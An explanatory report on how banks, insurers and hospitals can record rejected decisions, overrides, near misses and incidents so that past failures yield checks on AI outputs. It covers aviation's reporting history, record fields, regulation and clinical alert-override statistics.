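# Using incident, near-miss and override records to check AI outputs in banking, insurance and healthcare

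## The records, the checks and the case for joining them

A failure record is a stored account of something that an organisation refused, reversed, narrowly avoided or got wrong. Banks, insurers and hospitals kept such records long before they used artificial intelligence, mostly as evidence for auditors, courts and regulators. Many of them now run AI systems that score borrowers, sort claims and draft clinical notes. An AI output is anything such a system produces for use, whether a score, a recommendation, a draft, a decision or an action. Some outputs are wrong, and because failure records describe past bad results case by case, an organisation can use them to catch new ones.

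### Five kinds of record

A *rejected decision* is an application, claim or proposed action that a person or a system refused. An *override* is a person's choice to change, ignore or reverse an AI output. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or because something stopped it. In an *incident* harm did occur, and an AI system played a part. A *postmortem* is a written analysis of how an incident or near miss came about and what should change; hospitals usually call theirs a root cause analysis. Some invented examples:

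| Record | Lending | Insurance claims | Hospital care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected decision | A bank declines a loan because the applicant's accounts are out of date. | An insurer refuses a storm claim because the policy excludes flooding. | A pharmacist refuses an AI-drafted drug order because the patient is allergic. |
| Override | A loan officer approves an applicant whom the scoring model marked for refusal. | An adjuster raises a payout that the model set too low. | A nurse examines a patient and dismisses an AI sepsis alert. |
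| Near miss | A model accepts a forged payslip; a clerk notices before the money leaves. | A system closes a valid claim; an audit reopens it before the payment falls due. | An AI note-taker writes ten times the right dose; a nurse spots it at the bedside. |
| Incident | A faulty data field leads a model to refuse hundreds of sound applicants. | A model denies cover for an operation and the patient goes without it. | A triage tool ranks a stroke patient as low priority and treatment comes late. |
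| Postmortem | The bank traces the refusals to the field and adds a test for it. | The insurer finds that the surgeon's letter never reached the model. | The hospital finds that the tool treats a missing blood pressure as normal. |

One event can leave several records. The pharmacist's refusal is a rejected decision, an override of an AI output and arguably a near miss. "Failure" is a loose word for the first two rows, because most loan refusals may be correct and an override may itself be the mistake.

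Usage also differs between fields. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as a type of incident. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* explains that aviation reserves "accident" for substantial damage or loss of life and uses "incident" for events that made an accident more likely. An aviation incident is therefore often what a hospital would call a near miss. The definition varies even within medicine. AHRQ's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors*, a primer from the US federal agency for healthcare research, defines a near miss as an event that spared the patient "only because of chance", but then also includes events where early detection prevented harm. Anyone designing a check should distinguish the two, because an error that a nurse caught is evidence that a safeguard worked at least once, while one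 that was harmless only by chance suggests that no safeguard was in place.

### What a check does

A check is a test that a firm applies to an AI output before or after use. It passes the output, blocks it or sends it to a person. A hospital might route every AI-suggested dose above a set limit to a pharmacist. A bank might stop any AI-drafted refusal letter that gives no reason. An insurer might pull fifty paid claims a week and compare them with the policy wording. This is too late to stop those fifty payments, but it can end a fault that would otherwise continue for months. A check can pass a bad output, which is called a miss, or flag a good one, which is called a false alarm.

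The simplest reason for having checks is that AI systems can produce more outputs than people can read. If a claims system produces 10,000 outputs a day and a person needs three minutes to read each, reading them all takes 500 hours, a full day's work for more than sixty people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), a paper on the move towards artificial general intelligence, describes the limit as one of throughput, because someone who can judge the work of one AI agent well cannot do the same for a hundred running at once.

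Hiring the sixty readers might not solve the problem either. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about automation complacency, in which workers stop noticing the mistakes of a model that is usually right. Their concern is weak evidence of how often this happens. But complacency would make the override records less complete as well as the decisions worse, because a reviewer who misses an error doesn't record an override.

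Regulated firms have a further reason to join the records and the checks. Catalini and colleagues write that in finance and healthcare an error is "a reportable event with enforceable accountability". The firm may have to disclose it, explain it to a supervisor and defend the decision afterwards. Wei and Heim note, for example, that the European Union's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents to national regulators. A software company in a lightly regulated market can often repair a product after release, but a lender that wrongly refuses a thousand people may have a legal problem by the time it finds the bug.

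Nobody has a good figure for how often such errors happen. ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, published a survey in August 2026 of 124 people, mostly quality, safety, risk or compliance leaders. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The 35% may be the most useful figure, because knowing about such errors is part of most respondents' jobs. Nine percent, about eleven people, reported an AI error that reached a patient or affected a care decision. The sample is small, and the figures count respondents rather than AI outputs, so they don't give an error rate for any tool.

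### Where the practice comes from

The best-known model for learning from failure records comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines. United Airlines later said it had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, about its crews' confusion. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the FAA did not know what to do with the information.

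The FAA's first attempt at a remedy, a reporting programme opened in 1975, had received no reports after six months. AOPA recounts that the airline pilots' union told the FAA the system could not work if reports went to the regulator. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over and began operations in April 1976 on the principles that reporting would be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. The FAA gives limited immunity from enforcement to people who report within ten days, and it is not allowed to ask NASA who they are.

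A NASA analyst screens each report and removes whatever could identify the reporter. If a report points to a wider hazard, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it. The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million. NASA credits it with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential talk and tasks during critical phases of flight, and with the beginnings of the collision-avoidance system TCAS. Both resemble checks, because people turned reports of near misses into a standing rule or an automatic warning. The FAA recommends using the reports to find hazards but advises against using them to establish trends.

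ECRI has run a confidential channel for reporting problems with medical devices since 1972, four years before NASA's system opened, and NASA lists healthcare among the professions that later followed aviation's example and built reporting systems. ECRI's *Improving Patient Safety Nationwide Through PSOs* describes a collection of more than 8 million safety events and over 6,000 root cause analyses from American healthcare providers. (A PSO, or patient safety organization, is a federally certified body that gathers such reports.) However, according to WHO's *Patient safety incident reporting and learning systems* (2020), healthcare has yet to learn from its reports on the scale or at the speed of some other high-risk industries.

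These channels have only recently begun to cover AI by name. In August 2026 ECRI added an explicit route for reporting AI errors, malfunctions and near misses, including those that staff caught in time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that in November ECRI said it would work with the US Food and Drug Administration to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, and that it was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method. Its head, Marcus Schabacker, advised hospitals that buy such devices to agree on how to notice failures and who has the authority to switch a device off.

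Large banks built databases of operational losses partly because supervisors wanted evidence for the capital that banks hold against them. The international Basel rules define operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Since 2002, a consortium called ORX has pooled loss data from member banks. These databases cover losses better than close calls, because a payment that a clerk stopped in time cost nothing and so has no natural place in a collection of losses.

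AI also has a public collection, the AI Incident Database, which gathers press accounts of harm from AI. Partnership on AI introduced it as a descendant of the aviation and computer-security databases. The incident numbers on its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1,697 by September 2026. Incident 1,697 concerns a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman. A claims department can learn from the database what kinds of things go wrong in the world, but it will not find its own refusals and overrides there.

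### The economic argument for old failures

Those private files are the subject of a claim by Catalini and colleagues, who argue that records of failure are becoming one of the more valuable things a company can own. They start from two costs. The cost of getting a machine to do a task falls as computing power and available knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on scarce people. In words, their formula for one task is:

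cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth appears ÷ expert's experience

The middle term causes lenders the most trouble. A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, but a bad mortgage may look sound for years, and the lender carries the risk of the undetected error all that time. Experience lowers this cost because a seasoned underwriter can often predict how a loan will turn out. But experienced people also charge more, so using a better expert does not always make verification cheaper.

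In this model, a firm can safely automate a task only when the machine is cheaper than a worker and verifying its output costs less than the firm can justify spending. As machines improve, more tasks meet the first condition but fail the second, and firms will be tempted to automate them anyway.

Catalini and colleagues then divide a firm's private data into two kinds. A system can learn what to do from the first kind, which includes finished code, signed contracts and final reports. They expect this material to lose value because general-purpose models learn the standard form of most work from other sources. A system can learn what to reject from the second kind, which includes the redlines on a draft, the specific reasons a senior engineer blocked a release, and the log of near misses. A finished contract, for example, does not show the clauses a lawyer struck out. The limits these records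 show are often specific to one company, absent from public data, or visible only to a firm operating at enormous scale.

From there they reach the advantage of older firms. Incumbents in complex or heavily regulated fields hold "decades of failure knowledge". A new competitor can rent a model that writes loan decisions as fluently as the bank's, but it cannot rent the bank's history of loans that went bad and approvals that someone stopped. It would have to subsidise customers while it accumulated its own. Regulation strengthens the effect, since it sets a minimum of verification below which a firm may not deploy at all. (The same reasoning leads them to propose that governments treat such data as a public good.)

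Catalini and colleagues claim that records make verification cheaper, so they also divide the cost above by a quantity, χ, that grows with the stock of past disputes, incident logs and audit trails. Each settled case serves as a precedent, so the next one like it takes less time and skill to check. Suppose that checking a disputed insurance claim costs $15 of an expert's time, but the claim justifies spending only $10. With no useful precedents, χ is 1 and the insurer cannot afford to check. If precedents let the expert decide in half the time, χ is 2 and the cost falls to $7.50, which the insurer can afford.

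All of this is theory, and Catalini and colleagues present it as such in a working paper. Murray also calls it an economic model in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an account from the MIT business school where Catalini works. Catalini and colleagues assume that χ rises with the records and do not estimate by how much, in banking, medicine or anywhere else. The formula with χ also appears in a discussion of online platforms, which settle many similar disputes about payments and fraud. A hospital's near misses are more varied, so precedent may help less there.

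In the same paper, however, Catalini and colleagues consider traditional insurers "structurally blind" when they cover AI agents without data from inside the system, because actuarial tables are based on past data and agents' behaviour changes too fast for that data to be a reliable guide. The advantage then goes to whoever can watch the agents at work and collect their near misses as they happen, which could well be a young software company. An old bank may have long experience of human error but no recent experience of AI error.

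### What would have to be true

The argument holds in a particular bank, insurer or hospital only if the records exist, someone can read them, the failures in them resemble future failures, and the records yield checks that work.

The millions of hospital reports don't guarantee that the records needed to check AI outputs exist. According to ECRI, healthcare has no central mechanism for tracking how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach a patient. The people with the most to record may also have reason to withhold it. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who record their judgement supply the data that automates their work. A senior underwriter who understands this may well write only "outside policy".

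That entry would also fail on readability, because a refusal coded "other" records that someone said no but not why, and a check needs the reason. NASA gets usable material by employing specialists to go through the reports it receives. ECRI's collection holds roughly one root cause analysis for every 1,300 event reports, so for most events the report is probably all there is. Sorting free text in bulk takes far less work with language models, but they cannot recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

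Resemblance looks like the hardest condition for an old firm to meet, because its files describe the errors of clerks, doctors and earlier software. Some of those records still apply to AI, since a tenfold overdose is dangerous whoever wrote it. But an AI note-taker can produce a fluent account of an examination that never took place, and few old files will contain anything like that. AI systems also change after a firm has tested them. *The Verification Tax* (2026), a mathematical paper on auditing AI, calculates how long an audit of calibration (the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right) remains valid by dividing the audit's precision by the speed at which the model drifts. An audit precise to two percentage points lasts four months if the model drifts by half a point a month. The paper's own estimates run from months in medical AI to hours in financial trading.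 These estimates are for audits, and a record of a dangerous drug combination does not go out of date in the same way. A check tuned to last year's outputs might, however, become less reliable as the model changes.

A good record can still produce a bad check. After one forged payslip, a bank could flag every applicant with a new employer, which would overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that χ can flatten or even reverse when synthetic activity pollutes the records. Aviation's experience is encouraging, but it doesn't provide a measure of the benefit. After fifty years of reports, NASA calls the number of accidents prevented unknowable. A bank or hospital has one advantage, because it can test a proposed check on past outputs whose results it already knows and count the misses and false alarms before anyone relies on it.

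## Deciding what to record

A bank can test a proposed check on last year's loans only if it stored the model's inputs and outputs and how each loan turned out. It can't recover most of this later, so deciding what to record has to start before any failure. The work goes best in this order: listing the places where AI outputs enter decisions, defining the events that count, specifying the fields, choosing how to capture them, and setting rules for storage and access.

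### Where AI outputs meet decisions

Suppose an insurer uses AI on claims for water damage. One model summarises the documents, another scores the claim for fraud, a third recommends paying or refusing, and a language model drafts the letter. At each point a person or another system acts on an AI output, and an error in the summary can carry through to the letter. For each point the insurer notes what the system produces, who acts on it, what they can do with it and where their action leaves a trace. If an action leaves no trace, the insurer has found the gap before losing any data to it.

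A complete list of AI tools is hard to compile because AI often comes built into ordinary software. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute, recommends that hospitals keep a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, with its purpose, intended users and a named person accountable for it. It also recommends that hospitals ask vendors to disclose when an update adds AI to an existing product.

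Some uses of AI are too trivial to track. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by the technologist Kostakis Bouzoukas in The Regulatory Review, counts a case as AI-influenced when a model's output changes routing, priority or another consequential step, compared with the process without it. This excludes a spelling corrector but includes a score that sends a safety complaint to the back of the queue, even if nothing is refused. Applied case by case, however, the rule would omit errors that leave the process unchanged. If a sepsis model raises no alert when it should have, the patient's care stays the same and the case goes unrecorded. It is safer to list the points where an output *could* change a step, and to log every output there.

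### Which events count

Most outputs need only a brief log entry. Counting these entries gives the exposure, which is the number of outputs in which an error could have occurred. Thirty overrides in a month would be most of the outputs if the system produced forty, but fewer than one in a thousand if it produced forty thousand.

Rejected decisions, overrides, near misses and incidents need a fuller record. The definitions can be hard to apply to borderline cases, and if two branches settle these cases differently, their figures won't be comparable. An adjuster overrides an AI-drafted letter by changing the stated ground for refusal, but not by correcting a typing error. A workable test is whether the change alters what happens to the customer or what the firm tells them. A doctor who closes an alert without reading it has ignored an AI output, so this also counts as an override, although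 it is little evidence of what the doctor thought of the alert.

A dangerous dose that a check blocks before anyone sees it is a near miss, because something stopped the harm. A hospital whose check blocks hundreds of doses a day might count them automatically and write up only the severe or unfamiliar ones. If a member of staff overrides a *correct* output and harm follows, the hospital should keep that record too, or it will be left with only the overrides that turned out well. A firm should also record complaints about refusals that prove to have been right, because otherwise it can't work out how often complaints point to a real error.

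Some failures can't be tied to a single case. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued guidance on AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry body. According to Joyce and colleagues, the guidance describes patient safety events as including systemic errors that involve unsafe recommendations, declining performance or near misses. A form that requires a patient number can't record a model's gradual decline, so it needs an option for events that concern a system over a period.

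### The fields

Besides a case number and a time, a record that is to support a check later needs at least eight things.

The *input as seen at the time* is a frozen copy of what went into the system, including any documents it retrieved. A link to the live file is not enough, because the file may change later.

The *model and prompt version* identifies what was running. The Regulatory Review lists a build identifier, the governing instructions, the settings that shaped behaviour and the approval of any material change. The model's version number is not enough, because one new line in a prompt can alter thousands of letters. NIST, the American standards institute, recommends a separate database of system changes that records the reason for each change and how the firm tested it. A firm that rents its model depends on the vendor to announce changes, so the contract should cover notice of them.

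The *output* means the exact text or score, plus whatever the user's screen displayed. If the model calculated a risk of 0.52 and the screen showed only a red light, the record should include both, because the user reacted to the light. Firms can't rely on regenerating an output later, because a language model may give a different answer to the same input.

For the *human action*, the firm records whether someone accepted, edited, refused, ignored or escalated the output, along with their role and the time. If they edited it, the firm keeps both versions.

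The *reason* is what that person thought at the time, recorded as a short code and a line of free text. The cause belongs in a separate field, completed by a reviewer who investigates afterwards, because an adjuster can write "letter cites the wrong exclusion" but usually can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the data. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposed classifying AI incidents by source (model, data, configuration, tool, access, human oversight, third party or malicious use), type of failure and consequence. The company has a commercial interest in such data, but its list is a sensible one for the reviewer to use.

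The *later outcome* is how the case turned out, for example, whether an appeal succeeded, a borrower defaulted or a patient deteriorated. "Unknown" must be a separate value from "no problem found". The outcome of a refused loan may never be known.

The *date the outcome became known* is easy to leave out. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims in January and 1,000 in May, and appeals will eventually overturn 40 from each month. At the end of June, it may know of 35 reversals from January and only 8 from May. Without the dates, anyone comparing the two months will wrongly conclude that the model improved. The date also matters when the insurer tests a new check on old cases, because the test must not use information that nobody had when the claim was decided.

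*Severity* needs two ratings, one for actual harm and one for potential harm. A near miss scores zero for actual harm but may score the maximum for potential harm. If a firm records only actual harm, its most instructive near misses will rank at the bottom by severity.

### One denied claim

Here is a complete record from the invented insurer. A customer claimed for a burst pipe, and the policy excludes damage from gradual leaks.

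| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and decision point | Claim 20418; recommendation to pay or refuse |
| Input as seen at the time | Claim form, six photographs, plumber's invoice dated 3 March, policy wording 2025-B. No plumber's report on file. |
| Model and prompt version | Vendor build 4.2.1; prompt 17, approved 12 February |
| Output | 9 March, 10:14. "Refuse: gradual leak, exclusion 4(c)." Confidence 0.81, shown on screen as "high". |
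| Human action | Adjuster accepted at 10:16 without edits. Letter sent 10 March. |
| Reason | Code: "exclusion applies". Text: "Invoice mentions corrosion." |
| Later outcome | Customer appealed with the plumber's report, which dated the burst to a single night. Appeals desk reversed the refusal and paid $8,400. |
| Date outcome became known | 26 May |
| Severity | Actual: moderate (eleven weeks without payment). Potential: high (no payment at all without an appeal). |
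| Reviewer's finding | Source: data. The system recommended refusal on an incomplete file. Owner: head of claims quality. |

The case is both a rejected decision and an incident, and the reversal on appeal is an override that came eleven weeks late. The most valuable entry is the frozen input, which shows that the model had no plumber's report to read. A reviewer who opened the live file in June would find the report there, assume that the model had misread it and perhaps ask the vendor for a model that reads reports better. A more promising response is a check that blocks any refusal under exclusion 4(c) until the plumber's report is on file.

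The time stamps are also useful. The adjuster took two minutes over a refusal, which proves nothing on its own but is worth comparing with other refusals. If the insurer later tests a check using only what it knew at the end of April, it has to count claim 20418 as an ordinary refusal, because nobody knew otherwise until 26 May.

### Capture, storage and access

The adjuster typed three words of that record, and software, the appeals desk and a reviewer supplied the rest. That division is roughly right, because staff will mostly leave a form blank if it takes ten minutes to fill in.

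Automatic logs cover every case, but they contain only what passes through the system. If a doctor telephones the pharmacy to cancel an AI-suggested order, the log may still show the recommendation as accepted. Staff reports can explain what happened outside the system, if staff have the time and willingness to write them. Complaints and appeals reveal outcomes the firm would otherwise miss, but only from people who realise that something went wrong and feel able to pursue it. This is a particular weakness in hospitals. Joyce and colleagues observe that patients and families have traditionally been early detectors of harm, but that clinical AI is largely invisible to them. They suggest giving clinicians a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button as an early warning. A thumbs-down gives no reason, but it marks a particular output for someone to examine.

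All these sources have to share a case number. Otherwise the complaints department has a file about a burst pipe, the technology department has a log of a model run, and nobody connects them.

How long a firm needs to keep records depends on how long it takes to find out whether an output was correct. A year is probably enough for most claims appeals, but a borrower can default on a mortgage after three or four years. Keeping records that long conflicts with privacy, because the saved inputs contain medical notes and bank statements. One compromise is to keep complete inputs for all recorded events and a random sample of ordinary cases, and only the brief log for the rest. The firm needs the ordinary cases because it has to run a check on good outputs to count its false alarms.

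To limit access, The Regulatory Review suggests restricted viewing, redaction or structured summaries, provided that a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. Managers who decide on pay and discipline should probably not browse near-miss reports. Pilots would not report to the regulator that could punish them, and there is little reason to expect claims adjusters to report to managers who could do the same. Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry. Staff should add corrections as new, dated lines, so that the original reason remains unchanged if there is a later complaint.

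### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Until April 2026, federal guidance explicitly told American banks to analyze overrides as part of their ongoing monitoring of any model. The OCC (2011), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve, where it is known as SR 11-7. The guidance treated each override as a sign that the model had limitations or was in some respect not performing as intended. Banks were to "evaluate the reasons for overrides and track and analyze override performance". According to the guidance, a model often needed revision if the rate of overrides was high or if overrides consistently improved on the model.

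The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), drops all of this and does not use the word "override". The nearest term is "overlay", an adjustment that a bank makes to a model's output when the model no longer performs as expected. An overlay might add a margin to every loss estimate in a portfolio, whereas an override is one loan officer's judgement about one applicant. The new text encourages feedback from users and mentions documentation that helps a bank track "recommendations, responses, and exceptions". It also keeps outcomes analysis, the comparison of a model's outputs with what later happened, which requires the bank to store both.

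A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI (which writes text or makes images) and agentic AI (which takes actions) as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. A bank whose language model drafts refusal letters therefore gets no specific instruction on what to record about them. Even where the guidance applies, it is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws the older text and announces a plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Banks can still track overrides, and the 2011 reasoning for doing so is as sound as before, but a risk manager can no longer cite the passage when asking for a budget.

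Financial firms also have a voluntary framework, which the Treasury released in February 2026. According to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, it adapts NIST's general AI risk framework to financial services. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) reports that more than 100 financial institutions took part in the wider project and that the framework is meant for both insurers and banks. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) counts 230 control objectives, of which 21 apply to a firm at the earliest stage of adoption and all 230 to a firm that relies on AI throughout. Each objective comes with sample controls and examples of the evidence that would demonstrate them. KPMG helped to develop the framework and sells advice on using it. KPMG also lists SR 11-7 among the framework's references, but SR 11-7 went out of force within about two months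 of the framework's release.

NIST is more specific about records. Its playbook of suggested actions recommends keeping statistics on overrides, complaints, the time taken to answer complaints, and how disputed cases were adjudicated. It also recommends a database of errors, near misses and incidents, with the date reported, the number of reports, the severity and the response. A companion profile for generative AI, which myctrl.tools' *MG-4.3-002* reproduces, extends the tracking of errors and near misses to those systems. A bank could use it to fill part of the gap that SR 26-2 leaves. The playbook is voluntary too, and NIST is revising the framework behind it.

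American insurers may also be covered by a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state regulators, adopted in December 2023. Under the bulletin, an insurer should maintain a written programme for governing its AI systems, and regulators may ask for the supporting documents in an examination. The bulletin applies only in states that have issued their own version.

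Hospitals have fewer established practices to draw on. Joyce and colleagues found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when clinicians use AI tools, despite guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI. The Food and Drug Administration also has no authority over many administrative and note-taking tools.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets out, but the requirement has not yet taken effect. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products under Annex I. The stand-alone systems originally had a date of 2 August 2026, which an amending law postponed. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates that law to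 27 July. Annex III names systems that assess creditworthiness and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not name private insurers' handling of claims, so it probably would not cover the burst-pipe system.

Article 12 sets purposes for the logs but doesn't specify most of the fields. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the wording, which requires the logs to help identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and to help monitor the system after it goes into use. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. Banks and insurers keep them with the documents that financial law already requires. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated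 Logs* gives the same six-month minimum for the system's provider. Six months is too short for a lender that wants to learn from defaults. An automatic log also won't by itself contain a person's reason or the eventual outcome.

### How records go wrong

A hospital with a long-established reporting system may still learn nothing about its AI. For example, a nurse might report that a patient received antibiotics four hours late. A sepsis model had scored the patient as low risk, but the nurse never saw the score and the report doesn't mention it. The hospital files the event under staffing. In describing this kind of failure, Joyce and colleagues note that staff may not know a tool is part of their workflow, that frequent software updates change the risks, and that events go unreported or are recorded under the wrong cause.

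Duke's health system has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety report, so staff don't have to fill in a second form. When someone sets the flag, the tool's owners, a clinician who reviews AI events and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation. The clinician records the severity, root cause, remedy and potential for harm, even when no harm occurred. Dashboards show events by tool, location and class (harm, mitigated harm or near miss), adjusted for volume. Concerns that are not safety events, such as poor usability, go into a separate repository.

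This looks like a sound design, but the white paper doesn't say how many events the flag has revealed, and one of its three authors works in the Duke programme it describes. The flag also depends on someone suspecting that AI was involved, and nobody did in the case of the late antibiotics. Some health systems send any report that might involve an AI tool to a specialist, which helps if the specialist has access to the inventory. A hospital with good logs could also use the patient and time in each report to look up which AI tools had run, and set the flag automatically.

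Some software lets a doctor close an alert with one click and keeps no record of it, and an alert that nobody opens may expire. The hospital then can't tell whether the doctor disagreed with the alert, closed it by reflex or never saw it, and each case needs a different remedy. The log should therefore show when the alert appeared, whether anyone opened it, and whether someone closed it or it timed out.

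Reason codes fail in the opposite way, by producing plenty of data that means nothing. Suppose a lender's override screen lists twelve reasons, with "customer relationship" at the top and already selected. After a year, 480 of 600 overrides carry that code, and an analyst concludes that loan officers are favouring old customers. They may be, or they may just be accepting the default. The lender can find out by changing the order of the list for a month. If the most common reason becomes whichever one is now at the top, the codes don't reliably show why officers override the system. Leaving the field blank at the start helps, and so does a shorter list with an option such as "no time to explain". The next day, a reviewer can telephone a random few of the officers who chose that option, while they still remember their reasons.

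### The proof drill

These faults are not obvious from a policy document. The Regulatory Review proposes looking for them with a "proof drill", a recurring exercise in which a team from several departments tries to reconstruct one recent case from the records alone, within a time limit. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organisations rehearse for attacks because written plans hide gaps. Bouzoukas gives the example of a firm that uses AI to rank customer complaints. An examiner asks why one safety complaint received low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no time-stamped record linking the complaint, the AI output, any human review and the final routing.

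To pass, the team must assemble a compact file that an outsider can follow from start to finish. It contains four things:

- a time-stamped trail of the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits
- the system in force at the time, with its version, instructions, settings and approvals
- the inputs that materially shaped the result, and where they came from
- the person responsible, the checks that took place, a snapshot of the monitoring for that period, and the approved reason for any later change

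Bouzoukas suggests a 72-hour limit as a starting point for some workflows, though the limit should depend on the risk. A failed drill shows a gap but doesn't prove wrongdoing. The organization should assign someone to the gap, fix it and run the drill again. Supervisors could use the same drill in an examination, since asking for one file takes much less work than auditing a whole system.

The proposal includes no results from any firm that has tried it. Because it is designed for accountability, its list also omits how a case turned out and when the firm learned the outcome. A firm could therefore pass every drill and still be unable to build a check from its files. Adding one question that covers both points would fix this.

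Someone outside the claims department should draw the case at random, because the department will choose a tidy one. The case should preferably date from before the last change of model, since the old version and its prompt may already be hard to find. A single drill is weak evidence. If one file in five has a serious gap, one random drill has an 80% chance of landing on a good file, while the chance that twelve monthly drills all land on good files is about 7%.

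## Reading human overrides

Overrides are often the first failure records a firm analyses, because software can count them without anyone writing a report. But neither an override nor an acceptance proves whether the AI was right.

### Four combinations, two log entries

Suppose staff at the invented insurer handle 1,000 AI recommendations in a month, and 80 are wrong, meaning that a careful expert with all the facts available that day would not have used them. Staff override 100 recommendations, including 40 of the 80 wrong ones.

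| What happened | Number | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Right output, accepted | 860 | An acceptance |
| Wrong output, accepted | 40 | An acceptance, unless an appeal or complaint later reveals the error |
| Wrong output, overridden | 40 | An override |
| Right output, overridden | 60 | An override |

Suppose an AI system makes 80 wrong recommendations. Staff override 40 of them, along with 60 good ones, and send the other 40 on to customers. An analyst who counts every override as a model error will report 100 errors. That is near the true total, but 60 of the 100 are good outputs, so a check based on these overrides would mostly raise false alarms. An analyst who investigates each override first will report 40 errors, half the true number. Neither analyst will find the 40 wrong recommendations that staff accepted.

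Filling in all four rows requires judging both the output and the person's response in each case. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) did this for medication alerts in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, but most studies judge only the overrides.

### Override rates in hospitals

Hospitals have studied overrides longest, mainly through alerts that appear when a doctor orders a drug. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, such as a list of drug pairs that interact badly, so their override rates don't predict how often staff will override a newer AI tool. Anyone reading the logs still has to work out whether each override was right.

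Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Researchers usually judge whether an override was appropriate by having pharmacists or doctors compare it with the patient's chart and clinical guidelines. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts and from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts. Assessors within each study mostly agreed, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.79 and 0.97. But each study set its own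 criteria, so some of the variation between studies probably reflects how strict the assessors were. Five of the studies looked for harm, and all five found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

People who override often may still be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, examined eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Assessors considered 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. Of the other 158, more than a quarter put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, and about a fifth at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. An override rate alone would not have shown which overrides were appropriate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of hospital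 data systems, similarly describes an override as "not a direct synonym for fatigue, inattention, or unsafe care".

### Where the 88.2% comes from

An often quoted override rate of 88.2% for severe drug-interaction alerts comes from one Belgian hospital group, University Hospitals Leuven. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, examined its alerts from January 2019 to January 2021. The software raised 38,409 alerts in the hospital's most serious class, and doctors overrode 33,888 of them. Doctors had to type a reason and a password to override an alert, so they couldn't do it with one careless click.

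Quoted alone, the override rate of almost nine in ten makes doctors seem more dismissive of serious warnings than the pharmacists' review suggests. Leuven's pharmacists re-examined 14,320 of the overrides and took no action in 96.8% of them, because they considered the interaction irrelevant or the override justified. In the other 453 cases (3.2%), they sent the doctor a recommendation, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those.

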